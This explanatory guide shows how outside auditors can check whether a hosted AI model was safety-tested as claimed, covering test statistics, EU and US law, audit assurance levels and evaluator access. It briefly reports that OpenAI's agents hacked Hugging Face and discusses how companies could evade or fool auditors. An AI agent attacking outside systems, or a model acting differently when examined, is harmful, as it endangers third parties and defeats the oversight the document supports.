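# How to verify that a hosted AI model was safety-tested as claimed

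## What a safety-testing claim says and how it can be false

A hosted model is an AI model that outsiders can query over a network, while its weights (the numbers learned in training that shape its answers) stay with whoever serves it. Examples include the models behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. Companies run safety tests on such models before release and publish the results. For instance, they may send a model requests for help with crimes and count how often it complies. A testing claim is a statement that a named model version went through specified safety tests with specified results. Outside auditors have to verify such a claim without seeing the weights and usually without seeing the test runs.

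The provider is the company that serves a hosted model and makes or passes on the testing claim. Often the provider also trained the model, but a cloud company may serve a model that another firm, the developer, trained and tested. In that case the cloud company repeats figures it did not produce. EvalEval's *Evaluation Cards for Policymakers*, a guide to reading AI test results, describes a company's score on a safety benchmark as "a claim, not an audited fact". Regulators are taking an interest in such claims. In October 2026 the US Federal Trade Commission subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic for documents on safeguards and for marketing materials, according to Engadget's *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic following safety failures*.

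### What outsiders can see

Anyone with an account can send text to a hosted model and see the answer, a model name, a price and a response time. Only the provider can see much of the rest. The serving configuration is everything besides the weights that shapes answers: the system prompt (standing instructions that precede the user's text), the sampling settings that control how random the answers are, the reasoning mode, the numerical precision of the calculation, and any filters that block requests or answers. A provider can change the configuration or the weights without changing the model's name.

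Outsiders can still learn something about a model from queries alone. *SpecEval* (Ahmed, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) used 2,360 generated prompts to test 16 models against the behaviour rules that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google publish, with language models grading the answers. When each company's own model was the judge, the scores for adherence to the company's own rules were 0.816 for Anthropic, 0.759 for OpenAI and 0.64 for Google. These scores measure how the models behaved when the researchers queried them, but they cannot show whether a company ran a particular test before release, which version it tested or what the result was.

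Outsiders learn about a model's safety testing mostly from its system card, the document published with the model that reports its tests, results and safeguards. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, dated 24 July, is more than 190 pages long and covers topics including weapons-related knowledge, hacking, harmful requests and behaviour as an autonomous agent. Anthropic ran most of the evaluations itself. Outside testers contribute to many system cards, on terms that vary. OpenAI, for example, keeps the final say over what goes into its own cards, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025), part of the nonprofit's grading of AI companies.

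A few outsiders now see more than the card. Neely (2026), in *Safety claims are becoming legal claims (Anthropic and AP)*, describes an arrangement of October 2026 under which six staff of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, work with Anthropic's hardware and internal tools. METR may publish without Anthropic's approval, though Anthropic can require redactions in predefined categories. Most auditors have no comparable arrangement.

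### The parts of a testing claim

The claim "Our model passed our safety tests" is too vague to check. An auditor first has to split it into parts that can each be true or false separately. Suppose a provider reports that one checkpoint (one of the many versions of a model's weights saved during a training run) gave 10 harmful answers to 1,000 harmful requests. The table compares this invented claim with a real one, the result for single harmful requests to Claude Opus 5.

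| Part | Invented provider | Anthropic, Claude Opus 5 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Checkpoint | One named checkpoint | Final one, unless the card states otherwise |
| Serving configuration | No system prompt, no filters | (a) Developer interface (API) without system prompt; (b) claude.ai with a near-final system prompt; production safeguards such as real-time probes off in both |
| Test set | 1,000 harmful requests | Requests in 16 policy areas and seven languages; no total beside the result |
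| Attempts | One answer per request | No number beside the result |
| Grading | A classifier marks each answer harmful or harmless | An answer counts as harmless if it did not facilitate the requested harm |
| Result | 10 harmful answers (1%) | Harmless: (a) 96.34% ± 0.16%; (b) 98.54% ± 0.14% |
| Date | A stated day before release | Card of 24 July 2026 |

The two results for Claude Opus 5 show how much the serving configuration matters. The model gave harmful answers 3.66% of the time in the first configuration and 1.46% in the second, a factor of 2.5. The configurations differ in their use of extended reasoning as well as in the system prompt. The API figure combines answers with and without extended reasoning, while claude.ai always uses it. A provider that quoted the better figure for both products would be making a false claim about one of them.

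The same safety test can be run in different ways. SimpleSafetyTests consists of 100 blunt requests about severe harms, with a classifier marking each reply safe or unsafe. Stanford AIMS Lab's *SimpleSafetyTests* reports that the original evaluation tried each model under two system-prompt conditions, whereas the HELM Safety leaderboard, a public comparison from Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models, uses no system prompt. Tests also vary in difficulty, so a model that scores poorly on a hard test may be safer than one that scores well on an easy test. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes a set of test conversations drawn from cases that earlier models handled badly, and warns that the error rates do not represent average traffic.

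The number of attempts is easy to overlook. If a model gives a harmful answer to a harmful request 1% of the time, and each try is independent, someone who tries 100 times has a 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%, chance of succeeding at least once. Real failures tend to cluster on particular requests, so the chance will be lower for most requests and much higher for a few. In one of its tests of jailbreaks (prompts designed to get round a model's safety training), OpenAI counts the model as successful only if it avoids giving unsafe help in all n allowed attempts.

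A safety-testing claim can also be false because the grader made mistakes. A classifier counted the invented provider's 10 harmful answers. If it misses one harmful answer in five and raises no false alarms, the true number is about 12 or 13. Graders can also flag acceptable answers. In SpecEval, model judges marked instructions for cardiopulmonary resuscitation as violations because OpenAI's written rule on imminent harm asked for disclaimers and generic advice.

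Several steps between choosing the test set and reporting the result can also change the result. For evaluators, NAAIMES (2026), an international network for AI measurement and evaluation, lists these as designing the protocol, experimenting with elicitation (finding the prompts, tools and settings that bring out what a model can do), writing and running the code, tracking the results and debugging. In *Auditing the Audit*, Li, Fan and Zhuang (2026) checked their own audits of five safety benchmarks on two open models. They found five kinds of procedural failure, any of which could produce a conclusion without showing in the reported numbers. When they applied the same six-point checklist throughout, none of their results qualified as confirmatory. The case study is small, but its findings should concern auditors as much as providers.

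Dates matter because both models and cards change. OpenAI published the Astra card on 3 September 2026 and on 22 September revised the card's values for HealthBench, a health benchmark, to correct a misconfiguration. An auditor needs to record which edition of the card a claim came from.

### How a testing claim can be false

In the simplest case, nobody ran the test, and the provider invented the figure or copied it from an earlier model. Sending the hosted model new requests may not expose this, because an invented figure of 1% can happen to be close to the true one. The auditor needs logs, witnesses, or attestation to show that the test was run. Attestation is a statement, signed by the hardware, that identifies the program and data it ran.

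A safety-testing claim can also be false because the provider tested a different checkpoint from the one it hosts. Companies test throughout training, and the last round of training may come after the last round of tests. Anthropic discloses in the Opus 5 card that the jailbreak tests of its cyber safeguards used an earlier snapshot of the model, and says it is confident that the results carry over. Without that disclosure, readers would have assumed the results came from the final model. The practice is common enough that Stanford CRFM's *HELM Safety* (2024) has a separate symbol, in its table of who had tested what, for cases where only a previous iteration of the model was tested. In such cases, an auditor can run an identity test, a statistical test of whether the hosted model answers like a trusted copy of the model it is said to be.

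The claim "the model you are using was tested with this result" can also be true when published and become false later. A provider may test the right checkpoint and report the result correctly, then update the weights, lower the numerical precision to save money or rewrite the system prompt. Repeated identity tests can help detect such changes if the auditor also monitors the serving configuration. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) describes a more ambitious remedy, in which secure hardware certifies the whole pipeline at the time of the audit and users can later confirm that their answers come from the same pipeline.

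Sometimes the test was weaker than described because it used milder requests, a more lenient grader, or a filter that ordinary users do not get. Developers may also have trained the model on the test questions, in which case a good score reflects memorization. The discrepancy can also be an honest mistake, as with the HealthBench misconfiguration. A verifier can check for these problems by re-running the test with the original requests, or with new ones of the same kind if the provider will not share the originals.

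The falsehood that is hardest to detect from outside is a misleading selection of true results. Suppose the invented provider's model gives harmful answers to 1.5% of requests. A single run of 1,000 requests then has about a 12% chance of producing 10 or fewer harmful answers. If the provider makes five independent runs and publishes only the best, the chance that it can report 10 or fewer rises to about 46%. An outsider who re-runs the test may find that the published figure was lucky, but can establish that the provider selected it only with a record of all the runs or a plan filed beforehand.

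A claim can be false in most of these ways without bad faith. But *Don't Trust the Process*, a 2026 paper on AI accountability, points out that companies in a race may be tempted to overstate their performance because careful development takes time they don't have, and that restricted outside access makes overstating it easier. An auditor can usually show that a claim is false well before finding out why.

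### Hypotheses, errors and intervals

Suppose the auditor re-runs the test by sending 1,000 new requests of the same kind to the same checkpoint in the same configuration. Even if the provider told the truth, the auditor will rarely count exactly 10 harmful answers. The auditor can use statistics to decide how large a discrepancy chance can explain.

A hypothesis is a statement precise enough that the auditor can calculate the probability of possible results, for example that this checkpoint answers such requests harmfully at most 1% of the time. The p-value is the probability, if the hypothesis is true, of a result at least as unfavourable to it as the one observed. Suppose the auditor counts 18 harmful answers. If the true rate is exactly 1% and the answers are independent, about 1.4% of such re-runs would produce 18 or more, so the p-value is 0.014. This is not the probability that the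 provider's claim is true, which also depends on the base rate, meaning how common false claims are to begin with.

An auditor needs to set a rule before collecting the data. For example, the rule could be to judge the claim false if 16 or more of the 1,000 answers are harmful. If the model's true rate is 1%, the claim is true, but about 4.8% of audits will judge it false by chance, which is a false accusation. The opposite error, a false clearance, is letting a false claim pass. If the true rate is 2%, this happens in about 15% of audits. The other 85% correctly find the claim false, and this percentage is called the detection rate, or power. Power depends on how far the true rate is from the claimed one, and at a true rate of 1.5% it is only about 43%.

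A confidence interval gives the range of true rates that could plausibly have produced the observed count. For 10 harmful answers in 1,000, the 95% confidence interval is roughly 0.5% to 1.8%. If the test were repeated many times, at least 95% of the intervals built this way would contain the true rate. An honest provider can therefore report 10 in 1,000 for a model whose true rate is 1.5%, so the auditor has to decide whether the claim under audit is the count or the underlying rate. The interval accounts only for random sampling error, not for a lenient grader or a test run on the wrong checkpoint.

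OpenAI labels the brackets in its table of fixed jailbreak prompts as 95% confidence intervals, but Anthropic prints ± 0.16% next to the 96.34% without defining the margin there. Assuming the answers are independent, the figure is based on about 53,000 graded answers if the margin is half the width of a 95% interval, or about 14,000 if it is one standard error (the typical size of the chance error). An auditor planning a comparison would have to ask Anthropic which margin it used.

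### How many public claims outsiders can check

Two studies from 2026 tried to measure how much readers can verify from the published record. In one of them, *From Claim to Check*, Chaudhury took 61 claims from 16 public documents by 12 model creators and used a custom six-field reproducibility rubric to assess whether an outsider could validate each claim using only the information released with it. Only 13 of the claims (21%) were directly verifiable. The main obstacles were ambiguous wording, incomplete descriptions of the test protocol, and missing access to the context of the evaluation. A provider could remove the first two by writing down the parts in the table above, but removing the third can require sharing something the provider would rather keep private.

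Chaudhury presents this as a proof of concept, and the sample of 61 claims is small. If it were a random sample, the 95% interval around 21% would run from about 13% to 33%. Claims from the same document probably share faults, which makes the real uncertainty larger.

Mahule's *From Claims to Compliance* examined a larger set of 412 claims about safety, evaluation and alignment, taken from 24 HELM reports and 68 model cards on Hugging Face (a site where anyone can publish a model). It rated each claim on a three-point scale aligned with the policy framework of the OECD, an intergovernmental economic organisation. It found 38.1% of the claims well supported, with an interval of 33.5% to 42.8% from repeatedly resampling the data, and 20.1% unsubstantiated. Safety claims did worst, with 26.3% well supported, 28.1% unsubstantiated and the rest in between.

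The 21% and the 26.3% come from different rubrics applied to different documents, so they don't measure the same thing. Many models on Hugging Face are also free to download, so a sceptic can re-run a test whatever the card omits, whereas a sceptic of a hosted model depends more on what the company publishes. Still, the finding that safety claims are the worst supported is consistent with *NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims* (Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues, 2026), which argues that the most consequential claims are often the least reproducible because companies routinely withhold what readers need to evaluate them. Even the fuller reports have gaps. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) compared three of the most detailed reports of spring 2025, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and found that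 each included useful details missing from the other two.

### Unverifiable claims and unsafe models

Neither study's percentages measure how many claims are false. In its card for the Llama 4 models, Meta states that it evaluated their ability to automate cyberattacks, but it gives minimal detail and no quantitative results, as the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) notes. Meta may have run those tests with great care, but nobody outside the company can tell, so the right entry in an audit file is "not verifiable", with a list of what is missing.

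A safety-testing claim may leave out details for good reasons. Published test questions end up in training data, and people use published jailbreaks. The US Government Accountability Office obtained attack-planning information from four hosted chatbots in spring 2026 and withheld its prompts to keep others from using them, according to IBTimes UK's *US Watchdog Got Four Popular AI Chatbots To Help Plan Terror Attacks* (2026). *AI System Disclosures*, from the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration, adds that when companies disclose so unevenly, it is difficult to tell what a company is obscuring from what it does not know. Missing detail is evidence against a claim only to the extent that false claims lack detail more often than true ones, and counting unverifiable claims cannot establish that they do.

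A claim can also pass every check without establishing that the model is safe. Stanford HAI's *Validating Claims About AI*, a guide for policymakers, distinguishes what someone claims about a system, what they tested, and what evidence connects the two. In 2025, critics of AI companies' evaluation reports focused on that connecting evidence. Companies reported scores and concluded that the model was not too dangerous, often without explaining why those scores supported the conclusion or what score would have reversed it. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Report Summer 2025* credited only three of seven firms with substantive testing for dangerous capabilities linked to large-scale risks, and one of its reviewers wrote that the reasoning tying a given test to the risk "is usually absent". Weak elicitation makes the scores even less reliable as evidence of safety, because a model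 that fails a capability test without the right tools may pass it when a determined user supplies them.

In automated chemical and biological tests, Claude Opus 5 did about as well as Anthropic's Mythos 5, and slightly better on some. Anthropic concluded that Opus 5 stays below its threshold for help with novel weapons, relying partly on other evidence that Mythos 5 is the stronger model in that field. An auditor who confirmed every test score would still have to judge that inference separately.

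Two correct results about the same subject can support different conclusions about a model's safety. Claude Opus 5 gave harmless answers to 99.28% of single messages about suicide and self-harm that posed a potential risk, sent through the API without a system prompt. In longer simulated conversations on the same subject and with the same setup, it behaved appropriately throughout in 69% (±9 percentage points). The two tests use different criteria, so the figures aren't directly comparable. But a provider that published only the first result would be making a true testing claim, and a reader who concluded from it that the model handles longer conversations safely would be wrong.

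## What laws and audit schemes accept as proof

An auditor might count 18 harmful answers where the provider reported 10, but none of the laws and schemes described below sets a sample size, significance level or error rate at which a testing claim counts as false. They cover which records a company must hand over, who may test the model, and the penalties for a false statement. The auditor therefore has to choose a statistical threshold and defend it, taking into account the standard of proof a court would apply.

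### The EU's AI Act

The European Union's AI Act gives a regulator stronger powers to check a testing claim than the American measures described below. Providers of general-purpose AI models must document them, and providers of the most advanced models must also assess and mitigate systemic risks (risks of large-scale harm). The European Commission, the EU's executive body, has had the power to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026, and does so through its AI Office.

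The Commission can begin by demanding the documentation that the Act requires a provider to draw up, and any further information it needs to judge compliance (European Commission, *Article 91*). It might ask the invented provider for the 1,000 requests, the answers, the classifier's verdicts and a list of every other run of the same test. Borak (2026) reported on 26 August in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* that the Commission had sent its first requests to more than 30 companies in the US, Europe and Asia.

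*Article 92* of the EU AI Act lets the European Commission's AI Office test a model itself if the documents are not enough to judge compliance. It also permits tests to investigate systemic risks, particularly after an alert from the scientific panel that advises the Commission. The Commission may appoint independent experts to run the tests.

The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) sets out the detailed rules. It entered into force on 10 August, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*. Examiners' access may extend to everything the provider's employees can reach, including the weights, source code and hosting infrastructure. An examiner could then compare the hosted checkpoint with the tested one directly, instead of inferring a match from the model's answers. The Commission may also order the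 provider to switch off logging of the examiners' queries. That makes it harder for the provider to collect the questions for training, or to recognise the examiners and serve them a more cautious configuration.

The regulation contains one standard of evidence, though not a numerical one. In urgent cases, the Commission may keep a model off the market before opening proceedings, based on a prima facie finding of an infringement (one that holds at first sight, before the provider has answered it). Before imposing a fine, the Commission must send the provider its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a reply of no more than 50 pages plus annexes. It must impose the fine within five years of the conduct. Certain formal steps restart this period, up to ten years in all, not counting time in court. An auditor whose findings might be used in such a case should keep the raw answers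 for that long.

Under Article 101 of the EU AI Act, the European Commission can fine a model provider for supplying incorrect, incomplete or misleading information, or for refusing access to the model. The fine can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum is €600 million. Negligence is enough, so a provider that sent the Commission figures from a misconfigured test could be liable even if it didn't mean to deceive anyone.

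A wrong figure in a public system card is not itself on that list, although it may reveal a breach of another duty. The Commission can close most of this gap by asking the provider for the same figure and the records behind it. If the provider repeats the error in its reply, it has supplied incorrect information. But the AI Office calls informal "technical compliance dialogues" its first tool of choice, so many discrepancies may never lead to a formal finding.

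The EU also has a Code of Practice, which CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes as a voluntary tool for complying with the Act. The Commission reports that most of the relevant providers have signed it. Under its safety and security chapter (European Commission, 2025), signatories accept that managing systemic risk will often require at least the state of the art, and they commit to having qualified, independent external evaluators assess their models. The Future of Life Institute lists two exceptions: the provider has already shown a comparable model to be safe, or it could not find evaluators after reasonable efforts. An auditor who finds no outside evaluation should therefore ask which exception the provider relied on and request the evidence. The second exception would be hard to justify if the provider had offered evaluators only three days' access and none had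 accepted.

### California and New York

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, relies on developers' public disclosures. Its main duties fall on large frontier developers, meaning companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue that train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Each must publish a framework explaining how it manages catastrophic risk. When it releases a new model, it must also publish summaries of its risk assessments and the extent to which outside evaluators were involved. It may redact trade secrets and security-sensitive details, but must describe and justify the redactions and keep the unredacted text for five years.

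Under SB 53, California's Attorney General can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation, including for materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. The act exempts good-faith statements that were reasonable in the circumstances. Liability therefore depends partly on why a statement was wrong, which is irrelevant to an auditor checking only whether a reported number is right. The act gives the state no power to run its own tests on a model.

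Its definition of catastrophic risk also leaves out many testing claims. It covers incidents that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage, through routes such as a model helping with weapons or escaping its developer's control. The ban on false statements would therefore probably cover a false result from a bioweapons test, but not a false figure for how often a model helps with credit-card fraud.

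The version of New York's RAISE Act that the legislature passed in June 2025 came close to requiring what an auditor needs. It required large developers to record their tests and results in enough detail for third parties to replicate the procedure. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act that December after agreeing on amendments that moved it towards California's disclosure model, so the June wording is not a reliable guide to the signed law. Her office announced that the act would take effect on 1 January 2027, with penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones if a developer fails to report or makes false statements.

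The 2025 version of California's SB 813, a bill on AI certification, would give developers some protection in injury lawsuits if a private body designated by the state had certified their model. Relying on such a certificate would be risky, because developers seeking legal protection would have reason to prefer the most lenient certifier. Another California bill, AB 1405, would in its 2025 version require AI auditors to enrol with a state agency and give the public a way to report auditors' misconduct.

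### The White House Accord

The federal government has relied on voluntary measures. In June 2026 President Trump signed an order encouraging developers of advanced AI to give the government and certain operators of critical infrastructure access to models 30 days before release. Earlier drafts had set 90 days, according to Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026). The framework for these reviews was confidential. In a letter of 9 September, the advocacy group ARI and its co-signatories asked the President to publish it (ARI, 2026). Until an auditor can read the framework, the claim that "the government reviewed this model" leaves out most of what the auditor would need to check it.

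On 29 September, Trump and executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, SpaceXAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Mascellino (2026) describes as voluntary in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. Each company is to monitor its models during training and use, have an internal team check its internal controls, hire an independent external auditor or evaluator, and have a board committee oversee all of this.

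Under the Accord, an external auditor assesses whether a company's controls, monitoring and detection systems work as intended, which is different from checking whether the results in a system card are true. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the auditors report to the company's own board committee, and that the Accord neither appoints a common auditor nor specifies a single testing method. Two companies could therefore truthfully announce that they had passed an Accord audit after very different examinations. The Accord is voluntary and carries no penalty for a false statement, so a regulator would have to rely on another law to penalize one.

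### Consumer-protection law

The law on deceptive advertising seems the most likely to apply to a claim that a model was safety-tested. Under its 1984 policy statement on substantiation, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) expects a company to have a reasonable basis for an objective claim before making it. If an advertisement states a level of support, such as "tests prove", the company must have at least that much. If it states none, the FTC decides how much evidence is reasonable by considering the type of claim and product, the consequences if the claim is false, the benefits if it is true, the cost of getting evidence, and what experts in the field would expect.

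This rule makes a testing claim easier to check. A provider that advertises 10 harmful answers in 1,000 requests has stated its level of support, so it needs records, from before it made the claim, of a test that produced that count. If it has none, the FTC can call the claim unsubstantiated without establishing the model's true rate, even if a later test gives the same rate. The provider may object that a system card is a technical report and not an advertisement, but that argument is weaker if its sales pages repeat the number.

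Workado advertised its tool for detecting AI-written text as 98% accurate. In a complaint published in April 2025, the FTC alleged that independent testing had found 53% accuracy on general-purpose text, little better than guessing if half the texts come from an AI. It also alleged that the model worked effectively only on academic writing, although Workado had told customers it drew on a wider range of material. The company settled, and the FTC made its order final that August. Under the order, Workado may not advertise the effectiveness of such products without competent and reliable evidence, and must keep that evidence and report on its compliance. Workado paid no fine, but breaking an FTC order can bring civil penalties.

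Workado had advertised a rate for all kinds of input that had been tested on only one. The invented provider could do the same if its 1,000 test requests were all in English but its customers' requests were not. Because Workado settled, no court examined how the testers arrived at 53% or how large a gap would have been enough.

Pieces Technologies, which sold hospitals software that summarises patients' records, advertised a "severe hallucination rate" (the rate of serious invented statements) below 1 in 100,000. In 2024 the Texas Attorney General said the company's figures were likely inaccurate, but he did not publish a rate of his own. Pieces denied wrongdoing and paid no penalty. It agreed that whenever it advertises such a metric, it will explain what the metric means and how it calculated the figure.

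To support the advertised rate of less than 1 in 100,000 with 95% confidence, a company would have to check about 300,000 independent summaries and find no severe hallucinations. If it found even one, it would have to check more. An auditor can do this calculation before requesting any documents, then ask whether the company checked that many summaries.

Neither case involved a company that promised a safety test and then skipped it. The FTC's case against DoNotPay, which advertised a "robot lawyer", comes closer. The FTC alleged that the company had never tested whether its chatbot performed at the level of a human lawyer. DoNotPay agreed to pay $193,000 and to notify past subscribers, and the FTC finalised the order in February 2025. The complaint concerned an untested performance claim, not an invented test result. The FTC's subpoenas to OpenAI and Anthropic might lead to a case closer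 to that, but they are not findings.

### The four AI Assurance Levels

Financial auditors state how much assurance they give, usually "limited" or "reasonable", so that readers know how much to rely on their opinion. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes a similar scale of four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) for companies that build the most capable models. The table gives the paper's January 2026 estimates of when each level would be ready and what it would cost. The paper describes the cost estimates as having very high uncertainty.

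| Level | Duration and main access | What the auditor takes on trust | Readiness | Cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months; queries to several versions of the model, with filters on and off | Most of what the company tells them | Achievable now | $300,000–600,000 |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months; samples of test logs, internal safety documents, staff interviews | That the samples are representative and the company is not actively deceiving them | Early to mid-2026, with investment | $1 million or more |
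| AAL-3, high | Years; full access to models and training data, continuous monitoring | That the monitoring works and at least one auditor is honest and competent | Possibly early 2027 | Several million dollars a year |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; hardware checks, surprise inspections, several independent teams | That nobody has found a wholly new way to evade the checks or an unknown flaw in well-studied cryptography | Possibly late 2027 | Several million dollars a year |

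For a testing claim, the important step is from AAL-1 to AAL-2. An AAL-1 auditor queries the model and reads what the company provides. If the invented provider hands over a report of its test, the auditor can check it against the system card, but takes it on trust that the report describes a real test. An AAL-2 auditor reproduces a sample of the company's own evaluations, looks at logs, and runs an identity test on the deployed model. Brundage and colleagues expect this to catch negligence and the selective reporting of favourable results. The audit can still miss problems in tests outside the sample.

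Brundage and colleagues promise to rule out material deception only at AAL-4. At AAL-2, the auditor works from evidence the company has selected or could have altered, so a company determined to deceive can keep a second set of runs out of the logs. At AAL-3, the auditor can go anywhere and watch continuously, which should expose most concealment. But the monitoring equipment runs inside the company, and someone who has compromised it can control what the auditor sees. At AAL-4, auditors therefore also attack the verification system itself. They use hardware attestation, take apart samples of chips to look for tampering, send in separate teams that share no dependencies, and offer rewards to whistleblowers, though some possibility of deception remains.

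Proving that a company has no hidden model anywhere is much harder than proving that one named checkpoint gave 10 harmful answers to 1,000 known requests. An auditor with the checkpoint, the requests and a secure record of the original run could be confident about that result while knowing little about the rest of the company.

The levels also don't come with error rates. A conclusion at AAL-3 is described as "highly likely to be true", which could mean 90% or 99%, and nobody has yet audited a set of companies with known faults to see how many each level finds. Some of the paper's listed contributors work for organisations that could expect to conduct AAL audits, including METR and Apollo Research, although listed contributors don't necessarily endorse every claim.

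Two of the proposals would be useful at any level. First, if a company refuses access without a good reason, the auditor should draw an adverse inference, as financial auditors do, instead of leaving the item blank. Second, an audit's conclusion should name the model version and safety configuration it applies to, and lapse when either changes materially.

### Time and access

Outside evaluators often get much less time than AAL-2 assumes. SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests models' biological capabilities, agreed to evaluate OpenAI's Astra model in five business days before its release and got four, according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*. SecureBio reduced the scope of its assessment. Under AEF-1, a voluntary standard for evaluators that SecureBio follows, an independent evaluation often needs at least 20 business days. Dave Kasten of Palisade Research, which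 also evaluates models, told NPR that outsiders often get only 10 to 14 days' notice before a release.

Four days would be plenty for sending 1,000 short requests, but it would seriously limit tests in which a model works for hours on each task, or in which evaluators must first find the right prompts and tools. Suppose the auditor has time for only 200 trials and wants at most a 5% chance of wrongly rejecting a claimed failure rate of 1%. The auditor then needs at least six failures to reject the claim. If the true rate is 2%, an audit with 200 trials will reject the claim only about 21% of the time, compared with 85% for 1,000 trials.

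More time does not help if the evaluator sees too little of the model. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, point out that the EU's Code calls for "appropriate" access without specifying it. They propose three access levels, called AL1 to AL3, which describe what evaluators get and are separate from the AALs:

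- AL1 allows queries and little background information.
- AL2 adds limited access to the model's internals, such as the probabilities it assigns to possible next words, and substantial information about the model.
- AL3 gives full access to the internals, permission to retrain the model, and comprehensive information.

Next-word probabilities can make a test result more precise for the same number of queries, because the evaluator sees how close the model came to a different answer. Information about the company's internal results and test methods is at least as important for checking its testing claim. Without it, an evaluator who gets a different number can't tell whether the company's number was wrong or the two tests differed.

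Charnock and colleagues accept that companies have reasons to limit evaluators' access, because a leak could expose trade secrets or ways around the safeguards, supervising evaluators takes staff time, and long evaluations can delay releases. They think companies could manage most of these risks with methods from other industries, such as supervised reading rooms and temporary accounts. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, instead attributes the short deadlines to the fact that the companies "have all the bargaining power". He wants the law to require third-party evaluations and to set how extensive they must be. His explanation fits the SecureBio case, where OpenAI controlled both the access and the release date, but one case can't show how often evaluators accept terms they consider inadequate.

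### Payment and independence

An evaluator who depends on a company for future work has a reason to judge it leniently. Brundage and colleagues point out that this remains true even when the fee doesn't depend on the result, because the company can hire someone else next time. They want lead auditors to hold no direct shares in the companies they audit, and audit firms not to rely on any one client for a material part of their revenue. Other industries often set that limit at 10% or 15% of annual fees, but a specialist firm might struggle to stay below it with so few frontier AI companies to audit. At AAL-3 and above, someone other than the audited company would have to pay for the audit.

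METR, the nonprofit whose staff now work inside Anthropic, says it takes no payment from AI companies. But it does receive access to unreleased models and free use of the companies' products, which it says "incentivize[s] a cordial relationship with AI companies". It shares a research centre with staff of AI labs, and some people on the evaluation had close personal relationships with AI company employees. METR says that it has autonomy over its research methods and has recently adopted a conflict-of-interest policy.

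Accenture's relationship with Anthropic is more openly commercial. In September 2026 Anthropic announced that evaluators from Accenture, a consulting firm, would work inside Anthropic with access similar to an employee's. Accenture also has a business arrangement with another part of Anthropic to promote large companies' use of Anthropic's AI tools. When NPR asked about this, Anthropic did not respond, and Accenture referred to press releases that did not address the possible conflict of interest. This is not evidence that Accenture's findings will be wrong, but a reader of its first report would want to know how much the other business is worth and whether the evaluators' pay depends on it.

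Excluding everyone with a connection to the AI companies would leave few people to do the work. Andrew Freedman of Fathom, a nonprofit that has pushed for laws on independent verification, estimates that there are a few dozen evaluation organisations worldwide. Robin Bloomfield, a British specialist in assuring safety-critical systems, told NPR that people with the right expertise will probably have had some contact with the companies. Under the EU's implementing regulation, a past contract with a provider does not automatically disqualify an expert. When the Commission appoints one, it must consider shared ownership, staff and resources, and contracts with any provider over at least the previous 12 months. The provider may raise concerns about the expert, and the Commission decides.

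### The dismissals at OpenAI

Auditors also depend on employees willing to talk to them. Around the start of October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety and alignment researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. Two of them had helped investigate an incident that summer in which OpenAI's agents, AI systems that carry out long tasks on their own, hacked the software company Hugging Face. OpenAI had let the nonprofits METR and Redwood Research examine internal records of the incident, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026).

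Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact for METR. In a post quoted in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), he wrote that the company told him verbally it was firing him because of how he had communicated with METR. He said it gave no details. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he added. Balesni gave a similar account and denied ever sharing the company's intellectual property. Both feared that OpenAI would use the dismissals as a reason to pull back from METR.

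OpenAI rejects this account. It says an investigation found violations of clear policies on handling sensitive information and a breach of trust that went beyond what the three described in their open letter. In the 9 October statement reproduced in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, it denies dismissing anyone for raising concerns. It also says it is finalising contracts with third-party safety assessors and remains committed to embedding them in the company.

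Neither side has published documents that would settle the matter. OpenAI has not identified the information it says the researchers mishandled, and the researchers' account of what managers told them rests on conversations. The accounts could be partly compatible if Korbak shared something with METR that he considered part of his job and OpenAI considered confidential. When OpenAI announces its signed contracts with outside assessors, they will be better evidence of its intentions than either side's posts.

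Other employees can become more careful about what they tell an evaluator even without knowing who is right. KJZZ reports that the three warned of a chilling effect on their former colleagues. An auditor can reduce the problem by agreeing in writing, before the work starts, on which employees will answer questions, what they may disclose, and who decides in doubtful cases. The auditor should also ask for the logs, since a log of the 1,000 requests remains available after the person who ran the test has left.

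## Choosing the hypothesis and the tolerable error rates

Before choosing the threshold, which the law leaves open, an auditor has to decide what to presume. Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, treat an audit as a hypothesis test and compare its starting assumption, the null hypothesis, to a legal presumption. The auditor keeps the presumption unless the evidence is strong enough to reject it, and whoever wants it rejected carries the burden of proof.

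### The four parts of the test

Cen and Alur's test has four parts. For the invented provider they might be:

- The evidence is the set of answers to 1,000 new harmful requests, with the classifier's verdict on each.
- The decision rule turns the evidence into a verdict, for example by judging the claim false at 16 or more harmful answers.
- The tolerance is the highest false-accusation rate the auditor will allow, for example 5%.
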